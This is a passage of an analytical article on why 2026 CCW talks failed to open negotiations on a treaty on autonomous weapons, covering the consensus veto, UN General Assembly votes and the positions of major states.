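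Those questions were real reasons for a longer negotiation. Schialer's plan offered 30 days of negotiation over two years, as many as the experts had used in the previous three years, and the Americans could have asked for more. They had already suggested more sessions a year and special subgroups. But more time would not have satisfied their preference for a non-binding result or resolved Russia's objection that new prohibitions were unnecessary.

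The political explanation fits the United States and Russia better, but it does not fit every country with a strong military. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). All three also make advanced weapons, so having something to lose did not always lead a government to refuse. China is harder to place. It said it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but this committed it to very little because Russia was certain to object.

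### One veto and 163 votes

Decisions under the CCW need the consent of all 128 members, so the conference's failure is evidence about the most reluctant governments rather than the typical one. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference, gives the campaign's count of supporters. Under a majority rule, the same delegates with the same definition would probably have started negotiations. CCW members have not adopted a protocol since 2003, when they agreed on rules for unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

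The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily. It adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025 a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations received 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

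The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, but its main purpose was to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views, so it was easier to support than a call for negotiations. Still, the American position hardened while the definition was becoming clearer, which is the opposite of what the technical explanation predicts. Governments can also vote for these resolutions to show support without being obliged to give up any weapon.

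Autonomous weapons are a favourable case for the political explanation. Armies already use partly autonomous weapons in several wars, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Governments may be more willing to limit AI that nobody can control, since it would also endanger its owner. They also accept looser commitments on weapons, such as the understanding Trump and Xi reached that same month on military AI.

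Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty without the states most able to build autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". A treaty without these states could still bind dozens of armies and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would leave the most important developers free to continue developing them.
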